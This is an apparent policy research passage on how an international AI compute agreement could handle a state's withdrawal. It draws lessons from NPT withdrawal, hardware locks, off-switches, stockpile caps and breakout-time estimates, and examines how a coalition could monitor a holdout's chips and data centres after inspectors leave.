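After 2003, several governments tried to repair Article X of the NPT. They worried most about a gap in inspections. *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole* (Goldschmidt, 2015) explains that when a state leaves the NPT, its safeguards agreement with the IAEA lapses automatically. The state can then make weapons with the plants and material that inspectors had been monitoring, without breaking any treaty.

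The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) set out a common position that the notice period would start only when a state sent formal written notice, and that no earlier declaration could shorten it. This would rule out North Korea's claim that it had already served most of its three months. The departing state would freeze any equipment it had bought abroad, then dismantle it or return it to the supplier under IAEA supervision. Everything it had developed for peaceful purposes would stay under inspection. The EU also wanted suppliers to write these terms into their sales contracts. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left.

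Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, concentrated on the Security Council. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, proposed that the Council pass a standing resolution before the next case arose. It would work as follows:

1. Any notice of withdrawal from the NPT would automatically count as a threat to international peace.
2. The Council would meet at once to choose sanctions, which would begin on the day the withdrawal took effect.
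3. The five permanent members would declare that none of them intended to veto those sanctions alone.

The declaration would not be binding, and two permanent members acting together could still block sanctions, but it would make a lone veto more embarrassing and the first meeting unavoidable. Goldschmidt also wanted the IAEA to have wider inspection rights in any state it found in breach. If the state had not complied within 60 days, the Council would meet to consider sanctions. For plants that enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, he proposed separate safeguards agreements of an older type, which do not lapse when a state leaves the NPT. Suppliers would insist on such an agreement before delivering anything.

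Supporters obtained at most Security Council Resolution 1887, in 2009. The Council promised to address any withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a departing state stays responsible for earlier violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*. It urged suppliers to require that inspections continue after a withdrawal and to reserve the right to take their goods back. But the resolution was not binding, and its call for continued inspections did not cover plants a country had built itself. That call would have done little in North Korea's case, because the country had built most of the important plants at Yongbyon without help.

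The failure is partly procedural. Amending the NPT requires the votes of a majority of members, including every recognised nuclear power and every member then on the IAEA's board, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Goldschmidt (2008) thought any attempt would be "doomed to fail". The members' review conferences work by consensus, which is also hard to reach. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal among the topics for the 2026 conference, but that conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). One of the main obstacles was a sentence about Iran, which had warned a year earlier that it might withdraw under Article X.

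There were also political objections. Ford, a former American official who wanted stricter terms, describes these objections in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had reason to keep withdrawal easy because they might want to leave. Ford thinks Russia and China tolerated nuclear proliferation when it mainly troubled the United States. Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, already thought the NPT unfair because it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. They did not want to give up the option of leaving while those five failed to disarm. Supporters of stricter terms offered to penalise only states that the IAEA had caught cheating, but this won few of them over.

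Ford accepts part of the case against reform. The members had ratified a treaty with an explicit right to leave, and changing that bargain afterwards would be unfair. A state might even have a good reason to leave, for instance if its allies abandoned it and a nuclear-armed neighbour was about to invade.

A compute agreement could avoid the unfairness by setting the exit terms before anyone signs. The MIRI draft does this, but it also lets the Executive Council amend the treaty, so at first the United States and China alone could tighten the exit terms for every other member. This power would avoid the deadlock of the NPT conferences, but it would give smaller states stronger grounds for the complaint that the Non-Aligned countries already make.

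### Chips that need permission to run

Legal terms depend on someone enforcing them, whereas a hardware lock would take effect without a court or a sanctions vote. Scher and colleagues outline a version in which manufacturers would build every new AI chip to need regular approval from several states to keep working. If a member left, the others would stop approving its chips. Scher and colleagues left this out of their draft treaty, which relies on milder measures.

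Sanctions take effect only after governments agree to impose them, which took more than three years in North Korea's case. With hardware locks, the chips would stop working when their licence expired unless governments agreed to renew it, so a three-year disagreement would keep them off for three years.

After a state left, its chips would keep working until their licences expired. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so 10,000 would take little more than a day. A state with 10,000 H100s that renewed a thirty-day licence just before leaving could complete a training run about 25 times the ceiling. To prevent this, licences would have to be very short or expire after a set number of operations.

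The technology was not ready in 2026. Manufacturers already sell security modules and tamper-resistant casings, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) expects many commercial designs to be too weak, because companies hurry chips to market and plan for less determined attackers than governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours chip licensing but acknowledges that such hardware changes need more research. Finke also hopes for locks, but designs an agreement that would work without them. Locks would also not cover chips that have already been made, so the coalition would have to register and monitor those separately.

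The technical objection is that a state could break the locks on chips in its own territory. Aarne and Petrie rely mainly on detecting tampering and deterring it with the threat of retaliation. That makes sense against a state that cheats in secret, but a state that has openly left no longer cares about detection. Its locks would have to withstand attacks from a well-funded laboratory with thousands of chips to practise on, or destroy the chip when someone opens it. Aarne and Petrie include a mechanism for chips to disable themselves, but they regard physical protection as a much less mature science than cryptography and think an entirely new design may be needed.

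Governments would also suspect one another of hiding backdoors, with some reason, since people have long speculated that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the lock together and justify each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5 percent of a chip's price to 10 percent.

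A member planning to leave might also slip sabotaged chips into the supply. Aarne and Petrie would randomly pick about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. With 1,000 sabotaged chips, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 100, it would be under 10 percent, and 100 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to test a much larger share of devices to catch a small batch.

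The hardest objection is that key holders can use their keys for blackmail. A state might threaten to disable the chips that a rival's hospitals and banks depend on in a trade dispute. Requiring several approvals reduces the danger. Suppose five states hold keys and any three can renew a licence. Two hostile states could not shut down a member that kept to the rules, while a state that left with the support of one other key holder would still lose the use of its chips. But this only works with several independent key holders. If only the United States and China held keys, each could license its own chips and ignore the other if one approval were enough, and each could shut the other down if both were required.

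### Off-switches, stockpile limits and foreign sites

With a mutual off-switch, each great power could send a command to shut down the other's large clusters, and would do so on the day the other left the agreement. Unlike a licence, the switch would not need constant renewal, so a lost message would not halt a country's data centres by accident. The obvious countermeasure is to cut the cable before announcing the withdrawal. An automatic switch would be harder to block, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that shuts a cluster down when it exceeds a set limit. Ordinary remote shutdown is simple, but a switch that the cluster's owner cannot remove raises the same unsolved problems as a lock. It would also be a tempting target for hackers, since one stolen key might disable a whole country's AI. Dividing the key among several holders would reduce that risk but slow the response.

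Another approach is to build chips that can exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of neighbours. They could still run existing models, but a developer would struggle to combine thousands of them for a large training run. There would be no key that anyone could use for blackmail, and the restriction would remain after a state left the agreement. But this would work only if a determined state could not alter the hardware.

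A limit on stockpiles needs no new technology, only the chip registers that an agreement would have anyway. It would limit how much computing power a departing state took with it, though it would not stop anything on the day of exit. Enforcing the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP this way would require a very low cap. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, some 300 times the ceiling, so the coalition would have to cap a state's stock at about 32 H100-equivalents. A looser cap would still help if superintelligence needs far more computation than the ceiling allows, which is plausible given how many existing models have already exceeded it. States with few chips would complain that a cap kept them dependent on others. The coalition could offer them computing time in monitored data centres elsewhere, but they would still depend on others' goodwill.

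Members could go further and place their largest clusters in third countries. Scher and colleagues briefly mention this option, in which the host could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner left the agreement. Companies already rent computing power across borders, so the main work would be legal and diplomatic. The owner would worry that the host might read its data or threaten its economy to extract concessions. Encryption and international guards could reduce these risks, and spreading the clusters among several hosts would prevent any one host from disabling them all.

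The coalition would also worry that the host itself might leave and keep its guests' chips. Therefore, hosts would need to be states with little prospect of running an AI project alone, or the chips would need locks as well.

### A trade penalty that needs no vote

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can make the penalty for leaving automatic. Its members may not trade those chemicals with states outside the protocol, and the ban also extended to some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state that left would have lost this trade without anyone having to prove a violation or call a vote. The protocol exempted non-members that could show they were obeying its limits, so the ban mainly penalized states for exceeding the limits, not for being outside the treaty.

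Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade ban was probably one reason, but rich countries also paid for poorer ones to switch, and chemical companies developed substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved alone.

The MIRI draft already denies chips to non-members by default. A compute agreement modelled more closely on the Montreal Protocol would also stop members from buying AI services from non-members, much as the protocol stopped members from buying refrigerators from them. That might deter a government with mainly commercial interests, but it would matter much less to one that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage, or that could already make its own chips.

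### Strict terms and the willingness to join

Strict exit terms make states less willing to join. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to want a realistic way out. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and would therefore let the whole agreement end after five years unless the members had agreed on conditions for relaxing it or voted for a two-year extension. The MIRI draft has no end date. A fixed date would reassure hesitant governments, but AI developers could spend the last year preparing to race.

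The coalition can accept losing some potential members, since a small state that stays out is less dangerous than one that joins on easy terms, buys chips for ten years and then leaves with them. One compromise is to attach the strictest conditions to each chip shipment, as the EU proposed for nuclear equipment, so that a state accepts those conditions only when it wants chips.

That compromise would not work for the United States and China, which the agreement could not leave out and which would supply much of the hardware. Each would have to accept the same locks and seizure rules that it wanted for the other. Neither is likely to give its rival that control over its data centres unless it sees superintelligence as the greater threat.

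## Estimating how much time the coalition has

A state that leaves a compute agreement and keeps its chips can start training at once, so the other members need to know how long a prohibited run would take. They can estimate it from four quantities:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, which is commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so it is reasonable to assume that a well-run cluster achieves 40 percent of this peak, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

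At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 would take 29 days. In 29 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Together, these assumptions shorten any training time by a factor of about 2.5.

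The coalition would have the least time if a state seized its own monitored data centres. With about 80 H100s, a state could reach the compute ceiling during the draft agreement's one-year notice period. If it seized 100,000 H100s on the day it gave notice, it could reach the ceiling within hours and pass 10^27 FLOP before the notice period ended.

### A state cut off from new chips

Suppose the state keeps its chips but cannot get any more. Some will fail each year, and 10 percent is a convenient guess. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years, but that is partly because owners replace working chips with better ones, which a state under embargo could not do.

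Meanwhile the state's researchers would learn to do more with each chip. At MIRI's threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A state's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by its gain in efficiency. If 90 percent of the chips survive each year and efficiency triples, effective compute is multiplied by 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, each year. At that survival rate, it shrinks only if efficiency improves by less than about 11 percent a year, since 1 ÷ 0.9 is 1.11. The state could therefore train better models every year even if its chips wear out as MIRI expects.

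The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The price of running models with public weights has fallen at a similar rate, about threefold a year after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

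Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale of ability and compares models' scores on that scale with their training compute. Among the most efficient models at each date, it found an efficiency gain of about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

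But developers made these gains while also buying many more chips each year, and some of the gains may depend on that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the rest gave less than another tenfold. The total gain for 2012 to 2023 is therefore under 100-fold at small scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. Most of the difference came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding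 one.

A state with 100,000 chips is far above the scale of those experiments, and it would keep the transformer. But its scale would stop growing, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress should then slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where better algorithms help only if there is more compute to run them on, so capability eventually stagnates. Its counterargument is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because their budgets were growing, and a state with fixed hardware would look for other kinds.

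A holdout may also progress more slowly than the historical rates suggest, because those rates reflect work by laboratories worldwide, and the holdout might have only its own laboratories if the coalition stopped or classified the rest of the research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the gains is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people often assume.

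The table shows how much these disagreements matter for a state that needs a hundredfold increase in effective compute, by comparing annual chip losses of 10 percent and one third.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Effective compute after one year, 10% of chips lost | Years to a hundredfold increase, 10% lost | Years to a hundredfold increase, one third lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Progress stops without new chips | 0.9× | Never | Never |
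| 1.5× | Upper limit at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.35× | 15 | Never |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 2.7× | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 6× | *From AGI to ASI* | 5.4× | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 9× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8.1× | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The failure rate of the holdout's chips makes little difference to the coalition's deadline unless efficiency gains are slow. The coalition would learn more about how much time it has by watching the holdout's researchers than by guessing that rate.

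Cutting off chips still gives the coalition more time. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as well, a leading developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and increases a hundredfold in 1.7 years. An embargo would extend that to 4.6 years on MIRI's figure, and to much longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains are small.

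### What the formula leaves out

The formula estimates the time needed for one successful run, but developers first run many smaller experiments to choose a design. If those experiments used three times as much compute as the final run, the total time would rise from 29 days to nearly four months. The final run might also produce a weaker model than expected. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds large differences in performance even between models from the same developer, which suggests that results are hard to predict.

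Skill matters even more, since the same paper finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given capability. At that extreme, an inexperienced developer with 100,000 chips would achieve about as much as the best developer with 1,600. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a state might find good engineers harder to get than chips. It would also need good training data and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with a facility of about 10 megawatts. A new data centre might have to wait for its power supply, but a seized one would already have it.

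Other factors the estimate omits shorten the time. A holdout that starts from a released model skips the original training. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and both models' weights are public. A state with 1,000 H100s would need nearly five months to repeat the second run. The same chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in three days. A state can also get better answers from a finished model by running it longer on each problem, which does not count as training.

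Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After a similar invention, a coalition that assumed steady progress could suddenly have two years less than it estimated, perhaps without knowing it.

Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could also drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, without a large training run. If AI doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the state in the table would need 2.2 years instead of 4.6. The doubling might not last, because new ideas need testing and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests the state can run. The risk is greatest if the state already has such a model when it leaves.

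### Who has the chips

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip numbers from sales, customs and company records. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s had been sold so far. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, give 20.2 million frontier chips. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that about 60 of the largest sites have the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million by July 2026, though the count includes sites still under construction. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so any national figure goes out of date within months.

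Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries.

China's total computing power is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to Chinese owners, but Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated those in two ways, from reports of chips diverted from legitimate buyers and from evidence of resale inside China. The results overlapped, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI estimates that the median is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

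### Three possible holdouts

The next table gives training times for a state with a fixed number of chips and no further gains in efficiency.

| H100-equivalents used in one run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A poor state that relied on smuggling might collect 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, plus the smugglers' fees. The state could exceed the MIRI ceiling in a month, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take eight years even if no chips failed, and about 17 years if a tenth of the working chips failed each year.

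The state would do better to delay training while its researchers improve its methods. If they could triple efficiency every year, the state could spend two years on improvements and one year training, and after about three years have a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the original methods. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the best plan would take nearly seven years. Few poor states have researchers who could achieve either rate, so the coalition would mainly need to stop the state from recruiting such researchers, copying their work or buying more chips.

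A middle power with large data centres is more worrying. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3 gigawatts each in India and South Korea, and large ones in Saudi Arabia, Canada and Brazil. Britain, Germany and Japan are established supercomputing countries but less obvious candidates, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that they now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing. Many of the announced projects may never be finished, but by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, even a 100-megawatt site would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government that seized one could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The whole Emirati project would hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

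Foreign companies own or rent much of this capacity. Five American firms held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. These companies could call their engineers home and stop supporting the software, and a government that had never trained a large model might then need many months for work that the formula estimates would take 29 days. The coalition would be unwise to count on this delay if the state had spent its years of membership training its own engineers.

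A state with its own chip industry can replace some or all of the chips it loses. China would need to make about 200,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace a tenth of a stock of 2 million. That is a small quantity for the world industry, since the American firm Broadcom shipped ten times as many in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But export controls have kept Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, below 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

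China would still struggle to use all its chips in one run, because they are spread across many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The million-chip row in the table is therefore closer to an upper limit for China than to a forecast. But even with a tenth as many chips, China could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month, and it has developers who know how to use that much computing power. If the United States withdrew, it would take nearly three-quarters of the world's computing power with it, and the coalition would have almost no time under any assumption.

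### How much compute a dangerous system needs

The largest uncertainty is the formula's numerator, the scale of training that would produce a particularly dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what that scale is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even if inspectors could prove a state had used fewer than some number of operations, governments would still need a separate analysis to determine whether staying below that number kept people safe.

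Training a dangerous model probably takes more than 10^24 FLOP with the methods of 2025, since dozens of models had passed that mark by then without catastrophe. A state could therefore break the rules long before it had anything dangerous. How long before depends partly on the definition of danger. Barnett counts any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so, and training such a model may take much less compute than training a superintelligence. Suppose a middle power seizes 100,000 H100s. A member that puts the danger at 10^26 FLOP will think the coalition has a month to act, while one that puts it at 10^28 will think it has years, so the two could disagree about whether to bomb the holdout even if they agree on every fact about it.

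Nuclear planners do an easier version of the same calculation. They usually define breakout time as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, and they estimate it by dividing the amount needed by the number of centrifuges times the output of each. They know the amount fairly well, and inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a working figure. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep its breakout time at about a year. A compute agreement that left 100,000 chips in a member state would allow a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

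After breakout, a nuclear state also has to turn the material into a weapon and find a way to deliver it. North Korea had spent fuel ready for reprocessing when it left the NPT, and it still took almost four years to test a bomb. A finished AI model, by contrast, can be used immediately. Barnett notes that a developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so destroying the data centre may no longer help once training ends.

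## Confirming what the state is doing after inspectors leave

To estimate how much time it has, the coalition needs to know how many chips the holdout owns and what they are running. Inspectors can check both while the state is a member. Inspectors had left North Korea within three weeks of its announcement that it would restart its frozen plants, and a holdout could send them home on the day it gave notice. The coalition would then depend on trade records, human sources and national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and intercepted communications.

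### What the coalition loses

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre knows how many were there that day. Seals on the racks and cameras at the doors show whether anyone has added or removed chips since. Nuclear inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If it is interrupted, the next inspector has to count the chips again and may never learn what happened in between.

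Iran left gaps in the IAEA's monitoring record without expelling the agency. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges as well as the plants that used them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran retaliated in steps. It exceeded the deal's enrichment limits from 2019 and ended the additional inspections under the deal in February 2021. The agency's cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings. Iran then removed 27 of the cameras in June 2022 and barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in September 2023.

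Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, so at the end of May 2025 the IAEA could report that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. But it did not know how many centrifuges Iran had built since early 2021, and said it would be impossible to restore that record. Uncounted centrifuges could have equipped an undeclared plant. A coalition that could still visit a state's main data centres but had lost track of its chip deliveries would have the same problem.

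Inspectors can also help establish what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check this: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually verify compliance alone, so a member that defeated one method would still face the others. A state that leaves openly can shut down most of these methods at once. Only national intelligence is meant to work without the state's help, and Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear.

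The power meter is a good example of what the coalition would lose. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results. The site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, whereas answering users' requests produces no steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre and searched five-minute recordings for the rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings. At a site with no training, that would mean about three false alarms a day. A test that combined a whole day's recordings gave a false alarm at fewer than two such sites in a thousand.

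These figures come from simulated data, and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator does not control, and a holdout would disconnect such a meter.

### What outsiders can still see

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The location, size and growth of large sites | Whether a building holds AI chips, and what they are doing |
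| Thermal images | Whether a site is running | Which computations produce the heat |
| Electricity data | Large loads that hardly vary through the day | Whether the customer is a data centre or a factory |
| Sales, customs and bank records | How many chips the state bought | Where the chips are now, and how many more it smuggled or made |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, orders and results, if the right message turns up | How much the coalition has missed |
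| Defectors and informants | What a project is for and how far it has got | Whether the person is honest and well placed |

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a site with 10,000 H100s usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. An open-source image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The 10-megawatt limit rests on that one test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

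A state that has just left is easier to watch, because the coalition already has a map of its declared sites. The coalition can then use satellites to look for changes, such as a new building, a new power line or a cooling plant that has started up. Electricity data would help less, because the state's own utilities hold the records and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

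It is much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is now. Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier chips to the companies that own them but located only 15 percent, in a search limited to large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories make the chips, while about 500 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and most of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI.

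After inspectors leave, the coalition can still use purchase records to estimate an upper limit on the state's chips. Adding known deliveries and an allowance for smuggling to the last verified count gives a total that the state is unlikely to exceed by much. This works for a country that imports its chips, but for China, which makes its own, the limit would become less reliable with every month of unmonitored production.

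Any durable halt would also have to restrict research, as Scher argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but counting chips would not show the coalition what research the state is doing. Work on better algorithms lacks visible signs such as cooling towers, so the coalition would need intercepted messages or informants to detect it.

A whistleblower programme works because inspectors meet employees regularly and in confidence, which they could no longer do after leaving. Large projects still involve many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding builders and suppliers. But a government can restrict a project to a small group that it watches closely, and that group can shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

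### Training or serving

Suppose the coalition finds a running site with 100,000 H100s, and the government says the site is serving an existing model to hospitals and businesses. From outside, the coalition would have little evidence of whether the site is serving that model or training a new one, since both can use the same chips, cooling and power supply. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that watching from outside is "of limited use" for learning what another state computes. It can show broad features of a programme, such as how much the state is investing in chips and power. They think even cooperating states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computations, though a few years of serious work might change that.

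Training a model and serving it to customers are also becoming harder to tell apart in principle. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of this work is running the model to produce the attempts, which is the same operation as serving it.

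The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long this kind of doubt can last. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. By then it had begun a large expansion of its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites photographed some of the sites, but the pictures were not enough to establish what was being made there. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it.

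The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. He provided information that satellites could not. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares biological weapons with missile silos. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The paper puts AI data centres somewhere in between, because outsiders can see the building but not its purpose. The coalition could avoid part of the problem by objecting to any large cluster that runs without inspectors, whatever it is running. The MIRI draft already has this rule for members. However, the coalition could then be objecting to a site that hospitals really use.

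### Iraq, where governments made both mistakes

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found its declared material in order. They had no right to search elsewhere, and Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Intelligence agencies missed most of it too. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 Gulf War began, and inspectors later found more than 20.

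After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and over seven years they destroyed or dismantled most of what remained. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. When the inspectors left, Iraq still could not fully document its claim that it had destroyed certain chemical and biological materials in 1991. Many officials abroad came to assume that Iraq was hiding whatever it had not accounted for. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

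More surveillance may have contributed to the mistake. In 2002 analysts saw more trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites and took this as a sign of activity. An American presidential commission later pointed out that satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often, which could explain much of the increase. About a hundred reports on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up.

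A coalition could easily repeat this. It would watch a state more closely after the state left the agreement, and so would see more that looked suspicious. If 50,000 chips on the register were unaccounted for, some members would assume they were in a secret data centre, although the chips might have failed, gone abroad or been registered by mistake.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when few sites are training prohibited systems. Suppose the coalition is watching 1,000 suspect sites, of which 5 percent are training such systems. An indicator catches 80 percent of those sites but gives a false alarm at 10 percent of the innocent ones. The coalition then checks every site that triggered it with a second indicator that has the same error rates.

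| | All suspect sites | Trigger one indicator | Trigger both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Innocent | 950 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Share that are prohibited | 5% | 30% | 77% |

The first alarm is therefore right only about 30 percent of the time. A government that bombed every site after one alarm would hit more than two permitted data centres for each prohibited one. When two alarms are triggered, they are right about 77 percent of the time, but 18 of the 50 prohibited sites do not trigger both. Requiring a third indicator of the same kind would raise the figure to 96 percent but miss almost half of the prohibited sites.

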